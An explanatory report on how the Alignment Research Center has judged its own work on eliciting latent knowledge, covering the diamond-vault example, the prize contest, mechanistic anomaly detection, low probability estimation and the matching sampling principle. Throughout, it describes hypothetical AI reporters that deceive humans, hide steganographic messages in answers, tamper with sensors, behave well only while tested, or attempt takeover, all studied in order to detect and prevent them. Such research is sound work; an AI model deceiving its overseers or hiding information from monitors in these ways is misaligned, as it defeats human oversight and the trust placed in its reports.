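# How ARC's researchers have judged their own work on eliciting latent knowledge

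## What did ARC set out to do, and how did it plan to work?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who run them intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team. In ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report what it believes, even when no human can check the answer. This problem is known as ELK. ARC's researchers have since narrowed their goal, and they have more than once given a numerical estimate of their chances of reaching it.

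### Who worked at ARC, and where they wrote about it

Christiano and Mark Xu were at ARC first, and both signed a hiring notice of December 14, 2021, which is listed in the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. Jacob Hilton joined later. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on training models from human ratings and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2024 Christiano went into government. His website lists him as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and then at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hilton became ARC's executive director, the title given in *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

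Christiano returned as executive director in summer 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano said he planned to spend the next six months mainly on ARC's research while still advising governments and AI developers. That September he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The last ARC post in a listing of Xu's writing is dated September 13, 2024, and Xu is not among the five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) named on ARC's team page after Christiano's return, so Xu left the full-time staff at some point in the two years between.

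ARC's researchers have judged their own work in research overviews, hiring posts, comment threads and interviews. One judgement from 2026 is in a comment under a critical post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Others may appear in podcast interviews like Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Many of the written accounts are also meant to recruit. *Returning to ARC* advertises for a chief of staff and an engineer to automate the research, and the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which describes the fastest progress its author had seen since 2022, invites applications in its opening lines. People who are recruiting have a reason to sound hopeful, so there is reason to discount the tone of these accounts a little. There is less reason to discount the numbers, since some of them are unflattering.

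### The diamond and the camera

The 2021 report's running example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault through many actuators, and no human knows how to work them all. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

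This works for simple plans because people can follow the actions themselves, but they can judge complicated plans only by the video. Suppose the search finds a plan in which the diamond disappears but the camera still shows a diamond. That plan is selected because the video looks perfect. Yet the predictor's computation must contain information about the tampering, or its prediction of the video would have been wrong. ELK is the problem of extracting that information so that people can use it.

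Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to depend on it. Extra sensors may stop helping once plans become sophisticated enough, and the researchers think that continually adding sensors to guard the diamond against its own security system is a dangerous position to be in.

They want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room. The natural way is to attach a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's internal state and answers in words. People can train the reporter on easy cases. For example, they might have the vault run by a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anyone watching, and label the results. They would then hope that a reporter that is honest on easy cases stays honest on hard ones.

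To see how this could fail, the report supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. Given the variables you can observe, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The two nets needn't match. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters could come out of training:

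- The *direct translator* goes through the predictor's variables, finds the point where the diamond is, and converts that into the human's terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a human would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Here is how they answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Case | Can humans label it? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
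|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond undisturbed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Yes | No | No | No |
| Theft with obvious tampering | Yes | No | No | No |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | No | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the training data contain no reliable label for that row. They make the same predictions on everything else and get the same score, so training does not favour the honest one. More labels of the same kind don't help, and they can hurt, because if the people labelling make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator. If training does produce the human simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool the camera.

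### Builder, breaker and the worst case

Nobody knew in 2021 which reporter a real training run would produce, and ARC did not plan to find out by experiment. Earlier that year, in *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano had described another approach, in which he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. The ELK report turns this into a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might go wrong. The builder then says what the reporter ought to do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may respond that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

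The worst-case assumption makes the game hard for the builder. Most alignment techniques depend on facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how this changes with scale. When a strategy depends on such a fact and nobody knows it, ARC assumes the unfavourable answer. The breaker only has to show that a failure could happen, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption because they feared that a method good enough for human-level AI would break soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another.

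Christiano acknowledges that requiring a method to work in every case sets a much higher bar, but he argues that it could still make the research easier. Researchers can often think of one way for an algorithm to fail more quickly than they can work out how it behaves in practice. They can also spend their time on toy cases, since a method that has to work everywhere has to work in those too.

An obvious objection is that no real network will be a tidy Bayes net. Christiano replied that a powerful network will probably do some reasoning of that kind, among much else, and that he had never seen an alignment scheme that worked *because* the network was complicated. He doubted that a method that fails on simple cognition would work on more complicated cognition. That seems a fair reason to start with simple cases, but a method that works on them may still fail on the complicated ones, which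 he planned to take up later.

A failure story has to meet some conditions before it counts as a counterexample to an ELK strategy:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- Its answer is plainly wrong, about something concrete such as whether a diamond is in a room, and the case is not a borderline one.
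- It knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

ARC's researchers have no formal definition of "knows". They argue that they can do without one for now, because every strategy so far fails in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew.

The builder's solution must also use only slightly more computing power than the ordinary, unaligned system, and the trained model must run about as fast and do its original job about as well. Without these limits, a builder could propose that humans study the predictor for a few thousand years.

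Christiano and colleagues knew that many machine learning researchers distrust alignment theory because it lacks feedback, and they shared much of that worry. They argued that the game does provide feedback. A player can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can study failures that existing models are too weak to show. Players may be vague only as a shortcut, as mathematicians are when they leave a proof informal. If a player can't provide more detail when asked, that counts as a failure to learn from.

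Christiano compares this feedback to what researchers had in the early days of modern cryptography, when they told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. He concedes that a computer scientist can write down every vertex and edge of the graph that defeats an algorithm, but no one can write down every detail of a story about the world. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the story is plausible. In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to send him back to look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". This low bar makes each round faster, but it also means that a strategy can be rejected because of a scenario that will never happen.

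### A round of the game

In the report's first few rounds, the builder tries to fix the labels. The builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result, since the operator knows what the trick was. The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts and so spots any trick a human could devise. The builder then gives the humans AI assistants to widen their understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the step-by-step correction process that trains neural networks, may discover some things with less computation than any process humans can follow, in which case the vault's AI would stay ahead of the assisted humans given the same amount of computation.

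So the builder keeps the same data but trains the reporter to minimise the error on labelled questions plus a penalty. Both reporters have the same error, so training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

One approach was to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how humans think, while the direct translator needs only instructions for locating each human concept in the predictor, and these ought to be shorter.

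The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The human simulator's size stays the same because it depends on the human's Bayes net. The direct translator's size depends on how far the predictor's net is from the human's, and that distance can grow. For example, one predictor might model the world as rigid bodies, and larger ones might model it as molecules, then atoms, then fields. At each step, answering "how many people are in the room?" takes a longer procedure. There is no obvious limit to this growth, and past some point the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, is more complex than the human simulator.

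The builder then revises the strategy to penalise computing time. The human simulator has to run a whole chain of human inference to answer even one question, but the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The time this saves may grow with the predictor, whereas the complexity penalty offered no advantage that grew in this way.

This approach works only if the inference is hard. If the training cases are easy for a human to reason through, the simulator again takes a fixed amount of time to run, while a translator may have to consult a great many of the net's 10<sup>13</sup> variables. Some inference is intractable, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but it wouldn't separate the two reporters because neither could do it. The authors considered this the most hopeful of the counterexamples up to that point because a cleverly designed set of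 training questions might get around it, but they left open whether one could.

The builder next proposes penalising reporters that rely on information the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The penalty therefore now counts all the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer, as well as the reporter's own.

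The breaker responds with the case of a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, what the human will believe is already settled, even though the theft may still not happen. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore say "the diamond is safe" at once, so the penalty favours the dishonest answer.

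Christiano and colleagues described two more penalties in the report, and neither worked. They still counted the exercise as progress. They had initially thought the core difficulty was finding *any* training objective that favors the direct translator, and several of their ideas now seemed to do that in the simplest version of the problem. They were no longer sure that there was a fundamental obstacle rather than a series of technical ones.

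### What would have counted as success

The best outcome Christiano expected in *My research methodology* was a precise algorithm, some convincing arguments for it, and years of failing to think of a plausible way it could go wrong. He did not expect a proof of safety, and a great deal of practical work would still follow. He also allowed for a second "victory condition". If every algorithm fails, the failure stories might combine into one account of why alignment could be impossible, or of what extra assumptions it needs. For ELK, that would mean finding a single test case in which every known strategy fails and which weakens the intuition that the problem should be solvable.

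The plan could succeed in two ways, so it is less obvious what would count as failure. Presumably ARC would fail if it kept finding strategies that broke and nobody could say what they had in common.

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of how it could fail. He said the upper figure rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions", including his sense that an AI system deceiving its makers is a strange failure, which people ought to be able to avoid if they knew what they were doing. One commenter objected that deception is the default result of optimising for almost anything. Christiano reworded the passage but kept the intuition. He compared deceptive AI to insecure software, where a disastrous flaw can be both the default and an avoidable mistake. He listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method, and thought there was a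 good chance, perhaps 50%, that there would be no big theoretical insight and only empirical work would matter.

He gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists and a 25% chance of major progress on ELK within a year, enough to change the whole picture. In the report's introduction, ARC was more optimistic, expecting "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to solving ELK or by understanding what makes it so difficult. The two forecasts are compatible only if significant progress means much less than major progress. In March 2022, ARC published the results of a prize contest for ELK proposals.

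## How much of the ELK problem does ARC say it has solved?

ARC's researchers do not claim to have solved ELK. They have ruled out many strategies and are still pursuing one, which depends on a mathematical idea that nobody has fully worked out. They have since worked mostly on that idea rather than directly on ELK.

### The prize contest

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022). To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. ARC published a new counterexample for every winning family of proposals, so a prize didn't mean that a proposal worked.

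The number and quality of the entries surprised the researchers, but most explored approaches that ARC had already considered. The researchers said they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The convergence might mean that ARC had already found most of the ideas people are likely to have, though it is unsurprising given that the entrants had presumably read ARC's report, with its long list of strategies and failures.

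More than half of the winning entries that ARC listed belong to one family. The human simulator must give the same answers whenever the footage is the same, but the direct translator need not, so one could reward a reporter for varying its answers for the same footage. However, a dishonest reporter can also do this by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then describing that world whether or not it is the real one.

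The entrants tried to rule this out by rewarding only *useful* variation. They proposed training a second AI to do a task using the reporter's answers, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal activations, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI does well. True answers should help with the task, while random ones shouldn't, at least if the second AI has too little computing power to work backwards from the answers to the seed.

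The first counterexample is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A reporter could encode a message in its choice of wording, or in arbitrary answers it gives when the human is unsure. ARC believes such channels are essentially always available, so it gave only an honorable mention to proposals that failed because of this counterexample.

Some entrants closed these channels by removing everything from an answer except its meaning, or by asking only questions with few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so a reporter could no longer make up each one separately.

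That still lets the reporter choose among complete descriptions of the world that fit the footage. ARC's extreme example is the dark side of the moon. Nothing there affects the vault, so the reporter can describe it in any way and encode a message in the description. You can avoid that by not asking about the moon. But if the human thinks tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered with the cameras. The reporter could then use its answer about tampering, which is the question ELK is about, as part of the code. It isn't clear that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently. ARC assumed that in some cases it could, called this a substantive extra assumption, and gave prizes to the proposals that would work only if the assumption were false.

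ARC also found counterexamples to other families of proposals. Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second in the first case, half a second in the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then switches from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing has changed from the case before. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor but greatly changes the world it describes, so here the honest reporter's answers change abruptly.

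Three entries were proposals to train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only small updates to stay honest. This fails if a larger predictor adds a completely new way of modelling the world, because adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it.

ARC's researchers sounded least sure about compression, a proposal in which another model shrinks the predictor's state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reveal what the human will see. They had a counterexample, but they weren't certain that a reporter could carry out the strategy it describes in practice, and they acknowledged that the proposal makes a bad reporter's task harder.

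The contest therefore solved no part of ELK. The breaker had to make stranger assumptions to defeat the proposals, which would count in their favour if ARC were estimating how *likely* each failure is, but it makes no difference under the worst-case assumption.

### Looking for the normal reason

After the contest, ARC kept pursuing one idea from its 2021 report, which was to examine why the predictor's outputs are consistent with one another. ARC had called this the top candidate for a solution, and by November 2022 its researchers had moved almost entirely to it. Christiano explained the approach that month in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu.

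The approach needs a standard for what counts as an explanation, and proof is too strict. If a predictor simulates the vault's physics in detail, Christiano doesn't expect anyone to prove from its weights that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be there at the next. He, Eric Neyman and Xu looked for a weaker standard than proof in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022).

Twin primes, pairs like 11 and 13, show the kind of reasoning ARC's researchers had in mind. A number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Nobody has a simple formula for how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime, but if you presume that the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup>, and adding this up over all numbers predicts infinitely many pairs. You can improve the estimate by accounting for the fact that if *n* is an odd prime, *n* + 2 is also odd,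 which roughly doubles its chance of being prime.

ARC wants arguments like this for neural networks, in a form that a machine can use. It first called them heuristic arguments and now calls them heuristic explanations. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023) places them between formal proofs and mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn a network's weights into programs people can understand. A machine could verify them, as it can a formal proof, but they would be uncertain and open to revision, like the findings of mechanistic interpretability.

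### Catching a tampered camera

Given such explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would protect the diamond as follows:

1. People collect cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation of why the predictor, with the weights it has, so often predicts this appearance. There is plenty to explain, since the predictions agree across millions of pixels, several camera angles and a stretch of time.
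3. When the predictor shows a safe diamond for some new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation covers this prediction.
4. If it doesn't, the system treats the plan as suspect, however good the video looks.

If the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, it fails when a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, because the arrangement changes even though the picture stays the same. Christiano argues that even a copy perfect to the last atom would be flagged. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the swap was a huge disturbance that somebody engineered to leave everything looking the same.

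The detector doesn't need a description of fakes or film screens in advance. When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about MAD on the AXRP podcast, he first mentioned the attraction of detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. Christiano hoped that MAD would also expose an AI system that behaves well during training only to survive it, since a later betrayal would come from a different mechanism.

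A real network will have many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and nobody will know which of them are bad. ARC proposes to prepare the training cases carefully enough that the bad reasons together account for less than a small fraction ε of the safe-diamond predictions in training. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those predictions might then be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the detector looks for the set of this kind that explains the prediction worst, and flags the prediction if that set fails to explain it. This works only if choosing reasons is like picking terms out of a sum. The test would be worthless if the detector could cherry-pick individual cases.

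The rule produces some false alarms even on ordinary inputs. If a billion equally important reasons keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, the detector can't tell any single one of them from tampering. Christiano considered this manageable because people could make ε smaller.

Novel defences are a bigger problem. The diamond can look safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because someone rigged the sensors. If the training cases contain no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as unfamiliar as the rigged sensors, so the detector may flag both. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's forum copy of the post, thought that in the typical important case we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons, and gave the example of a safe cure for cancer. This is a strong objection, and Christiano himself wrote that ELK requires generalising to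 unfamiliar situations, even if other uses of mechanistic anomaly detection can simply flag them for people to look at.

His proposed repair adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody comes, or when a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is safe. The detector would look for explanations of why each sensor looks normal and why the two agree. It could then accept a defence it had never seen, as long as the sensors still agreed because the diamond was safe. Tampering could explain each reading separately, but it isn't needed to explain why the sensors agreed in training. The detector can therefore leave tampering out of its explanation of the agreement. If tampering then made both sensors look normal, their agreement would be unexplained and the detector would raise the alarm. Whether any of this works depends on how explanations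 break into parts, which ARC didn't yet know, so the researchers set the repair aside for the time being.

By the end of 2022, ARC had replaced ELK with other problems. About a third of its research went into defining an explanation, and another third into using explanations to detect anomalies. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a related worry, that two mechanisms might differ with no efficient way to tell them apart. ARC also had to find the explanations, and Christiano saw a good chance that this would prove impossible, by ARC's plan or any other. He wrote that if finding them turned out to be the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem". ARC couldn't claim that yet, because the other problems were also unsolved.

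### An incomplete public case

In 2023 ARC's theory team had three permanent members, Christiano, Xu and Hilton, and was hiring. The hiring post promised a progress update in the coming weeks. In the comments, one reader complained that *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discussed its uses in machine learning only in a brief final appendix. The reader saw no reason for anyone to drop other work for these problems, except deference to a vision that ARC had not yet explained.

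An ARC researcher replied that this was a reasonable view. The researcher conceded that ARC's writing on how the new tools might help with ELK was "not particularly clear" and didn't give a complete picture. The team had concentrated on building the tools because it was fairly convinced they would be useful and thought building them was the main technical risk.

The same researcher described a second, more straightforward use, for cases where people have a reliable test for catastrophic actions but can't run it on everything a model does. A good estimator could be used to estimate the probability that the model fails the test, even if failures are too rare to show up in training, and training could then lower that probability. The researcher thought of this and ELK as, in some sense, the two halves of the alignment problem.

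A theorist who joined ARC that October volunteered to write up the agenda for the public but never managed to present it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. The theorist published an account only after leaving in January 2025. If someone who worked with them every day had this much trouble, outsiders are unlikely to have known clearly what ARC thought it had achieved.

### ELK as one of two subproblems

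Hilton published a fuller overview in October 2024, built around a diagram with four levels of detail. The first level shows only ARC's overall aim, which is to align AI systems using methods that keep working as the systems become more capable. The second level divides that aim into ELK and alignment robustness. Alignment robustness means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The third level adds heuristic explanations, which ARC hopes will help it make progress on both.

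The fourth level shows how they would help. For ELK, it lists MAD and a variant called safe distillation, which requires a formal specification of whatever people want the model to report. For alignment robustness, it lists low probability estimation (LPE), the task of estimating how often a model would produce a very rare kind of output.

ARC was now working day to day on something that might help with either subproblem, and no longer on ELK alone. Hilton also wrote that ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. He didn't list them, but they presumably include the penalties on complexity, computing time and late information, none of which relies on an explanation.

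Low probability estimation (LPE) can help when searching for catastrophic inputs fails. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a cryptographic hash of its input (a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse) has one particular value. No search will find that input, but you can treat the hash as random and calculate how often the value should come up. ARC would then prefer a model if it can find no reason, even a hypothetical one, why the model would ever behave catastrophically.

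Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested LPE on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They compared a method inspired by heuristic explanations with two others: running the model on random inputs and counting how often the rare output appears, and searching for inputs that produce it. The new method beat random sampling but not the searches.

Random sampling is easy to beat when outputs are rare. If an output occurs once in a billion inputs, a million samples will miss it 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of zero. Losing to the searches matters more, since LPE is supposed to help where searches fail. Hilton points out that there are still theoretical cases where they fail, such as the hash. The study is mainly relevant to alignment robustness, and it provides no evidence that MAD can distinguish a real diamond from a rigged camera.

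Hilton's overview also lists questions that ARC had yet to answer about heuristic explanations themselves:

- How good is a given explanation? ARC had a framework for measuring this, called surprise accounting, but it was informal and many details were missing.
- Which behaviour should an explanation cover? Explaining everything well looked too hard, so the search would have to concentrate on behaviour that could be catastrophic. Hilton calls this capacity allocation.
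- How can an algorithm choose an explanation without biasing the estimate that comes out of it?
- What mathematical form should explanations take, and which formal properties should they have?
- Does every behaviour have an explanation? ARC's method needs this in the worst case, and calls it the no-coincidence principle. A counterexample could block the whole approach.
- What should an explanation do with facts that a model has simply absorbed from experience, like the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess?

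Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC had changed its mind about two of these. It no longer expects to need capacity allocation to explain a computation, and it now intends to explain the value of a queen in chess, because that follows from the rules. Only regularities in data from the outside world would count as brute facts. He thinks this makes the goal clearer but acknowledges that it also makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

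### What remained in 2026

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) had been ARC's plan for ELK, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), evidently by Mike Winer, lists it as the only optional ingredient of five for aligning a powerful AI system. The first ingredient is a set of estimators that could match random sampling with the same amount of computation, and most of ARC's recent progress has been there.

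Winer, speaking only for himself, writes that nobody has turned MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work," he says, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set MAD aside while they first try to understand why models perform well.

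This is hard to reconcile with the fairly definite procedure Christiano described in 2022. But that procedure assumed that explanations exist and divide neatly into parts, and Winer's remarks suggest that nobody has shown that the second assumption holds. ARC seems to have had an outline of a solution to ELK whose most important steps were still described only in words.

Christiano is more hopeful than Winer about this part of the agenda, though he too has postponed it. In replies to readers of the announcement of his return, he explained that ARC is currently working on purely computational phenomena, which have exact meanings. A second phase will cover things people can observe, which are still easy to define. That leaves hidden facts with no good definition, such as whether a diamond is present. He would like to define the diamond's presence as the property that causes certain regularities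 in what people observe, but calls his thoughts on why this should work "far from a complete story". He says ARC hasn't spent much time on the question recently because he expects the real bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

Until then, Christiano suggests asking about things that people could check. ARC's tools would never show that a model is "trying" to take over, but you could use them to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins, unless the AI system would fool the investigators as well, which is the old case of undetectable tampering. You could then ask what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thinks that being able to answer this kind of question would get ARC most of what it wants.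 He doesn't consider it bulletproof, and someone would still have to work out how to ask about the diamond itself in the cases it misses.

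## Why did ARC adopt a narrower goal in 2025, and what has it achieved?

ARC's researchers wanted a goal that would let them check whether their methods worked. In 2025 they set out to compete with random sampling at estimating what a neural network does on average. They have since beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, but not on trained networks with more than a few dozen parameters.

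### Three obstacles seen from inside

David Matolcsi, the theorist who left ARC in January 2025, described the obstacles to the older plan in three posts that spring. Matolcsi's biggest fear in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is what ARC calls empirical regularities, facts that a model has absorbed from its training data and that nothing inside the model explains. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people write it that way, and an explanation of the model has to take this as given. But if the explanation may also take it as given that the model behaves nicely when asked to, it is useless for safety, because it could miss that the nice behavior is deceptive.

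At the time, ARC still planned to have an automated search concentrate on the most important behaviour, and Matolcsi didn't see how to design the score that would guide it. For example, a model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but have no theory connecting the two. A score that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to rediscover Newton's law of gravity, and it might run out of compute before reaching anything relevant to deception.

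Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC can prefer simple facts instead of drawing a line between facts to explain and facts to accept. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer is plausible, but ARC hasn't tested it yet.

The post on *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* returns to the problem of novel defences. Matolcsi says everyone at ARC agreed that a detector working only from examples would probably raise a false alarm if, say, the vault's AI used nanobots to shoot down a robber's nanobots. They disagreed about how often such false alarms would happen. Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill.

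ARC's proposed fix was to treat a plan as suspect if carrying out only part of it would make the cameras disagree. Half of a plan to rig the cameras may leave one showing a diamond and another an empty vault. With only half of an honest defence, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. However, if the robber is the one rigging the cameras, an honest AI that protects all of them would also look suspect, because half of its defence would leave some exposed. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

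Matolcsi also doubted Christiano's hope that MAD would catch a model that behaves well only to gain power, because such a model would have the same reason for betraying people as it had for behaving well in training.

Matolcsi's main worry in *Low Probability Estimation* is that the task may be impossible. For example, it could involve estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from the dictionary, to write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you". There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that Matolcsi couldn't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. ARC usually responded that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows", but Matolcsi never managed to understand this standard.

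Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe might not help. A model could be disposed to seize power when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored. The right factors would almost never appear in inputs that people construct beforehand, so the estimate would be astronomically small, and training to reduce it would hardly change the model.

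Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommended Matolcsi's series on ARC's own blog as useful for understanding objections to ARC's vision, and offered no rebuttal. In the comments under the first post, an ARC researcher said that Matolcsi had done justice to the objections that worried the researcher most, including false alarms and empirical regularities. The researcher preferred to defend a more limited aim, a theory of explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, and thought ARC's top priority should be to find concrete cruxes and test them.

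### A goal with a benchmark

Eric Neyman, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, says ARC previously had no particular standard for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. Random sampling gave it a benchmark. Anyone can run a network on *N* random inputs, average the results, and compare the error with that of another method using the same amount of computation.

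Neyman also considers the new goal more directly useful, because it would help with training a model to make catastrophes less likely, as judged by a second AI system called the catastrophe detector. In Neyman's version of this plan, another process searches during training for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely. ARC's new goal addresses the difficulty of measuring how often catastrophes happen when they are very rare, but not the risk that a model cleverer than the detector will fool it.

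Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random inputs include no catastrophe is (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99%, so the test would rarely distinguish this model from a perfectly safe one. The average of *N* samples has an expected squared error of σ<sup>2</sup>/*N*, where σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the output across inputs. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is one in 100,000, ten times the true probability. Reducing it to a tenth of the true probability would take about 100 million samples.

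Knowing how the model works could greatly reduce the computation this takes. In Neyman's example, the detector raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and you can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. You can therefore estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10<sup>−18</sup>. This takes about three million samples, compared with roughly 10<sup>18</sup> if you wait for all three conditions to occur together.

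ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that this kind of reasoning can always at least keep up with sampling. It says that every type of network has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for any *N*:

- The estimator takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network on *N* inputs.
- Its expected squared error is at most σ<sup>2</sup>/*N*.
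- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure of the network.

As stated, an explanation could meet this goal just by containing the answer. ARC therefore tests the estimator on a question chosen at random from a large family, and averages the error over the family. In another version, an algorithm must build the explanation while the network trains, in about the time the training takes, because an explanation is useless if nobody can find it.

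ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that a network will behave on unchecked inputs as it did on checked ones. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all hundred inputs you try, while the only available explanation predicts an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, counting only the hundred checked inputs, until someone supplies an explanation of why the others should also give 1. This makes sense for a network that may behave well only when people are testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

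Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, an estimator that answered zero would be wrong by only one in a million. With 10,000 samples, the principle allows a typical error of one in 100,000, which is ten times as large. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

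### Beating sampling on random networks

ARC first tried to beat sampling on mathematical problems, such as estimating the probability that a random direction in space satisfies a set of randomly chosen inequalities, and then moved to neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs that follow a bell curve.

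ARC's estimator does this without running the network. It tracks cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The estimate passes through the network as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, whose cumulants are known exactly. Each input has an average of zero and a variance of one, and all the other cumulants are zero.
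2. When a layer multiplies by its weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
3. When the layer applies ReLU, approximate ReLU by a series of polynomials, keep the leading terms, and use them to calculate the new cumulants.
4. Repeat this for each layer. The first-order cumulants at the end are the estimate.

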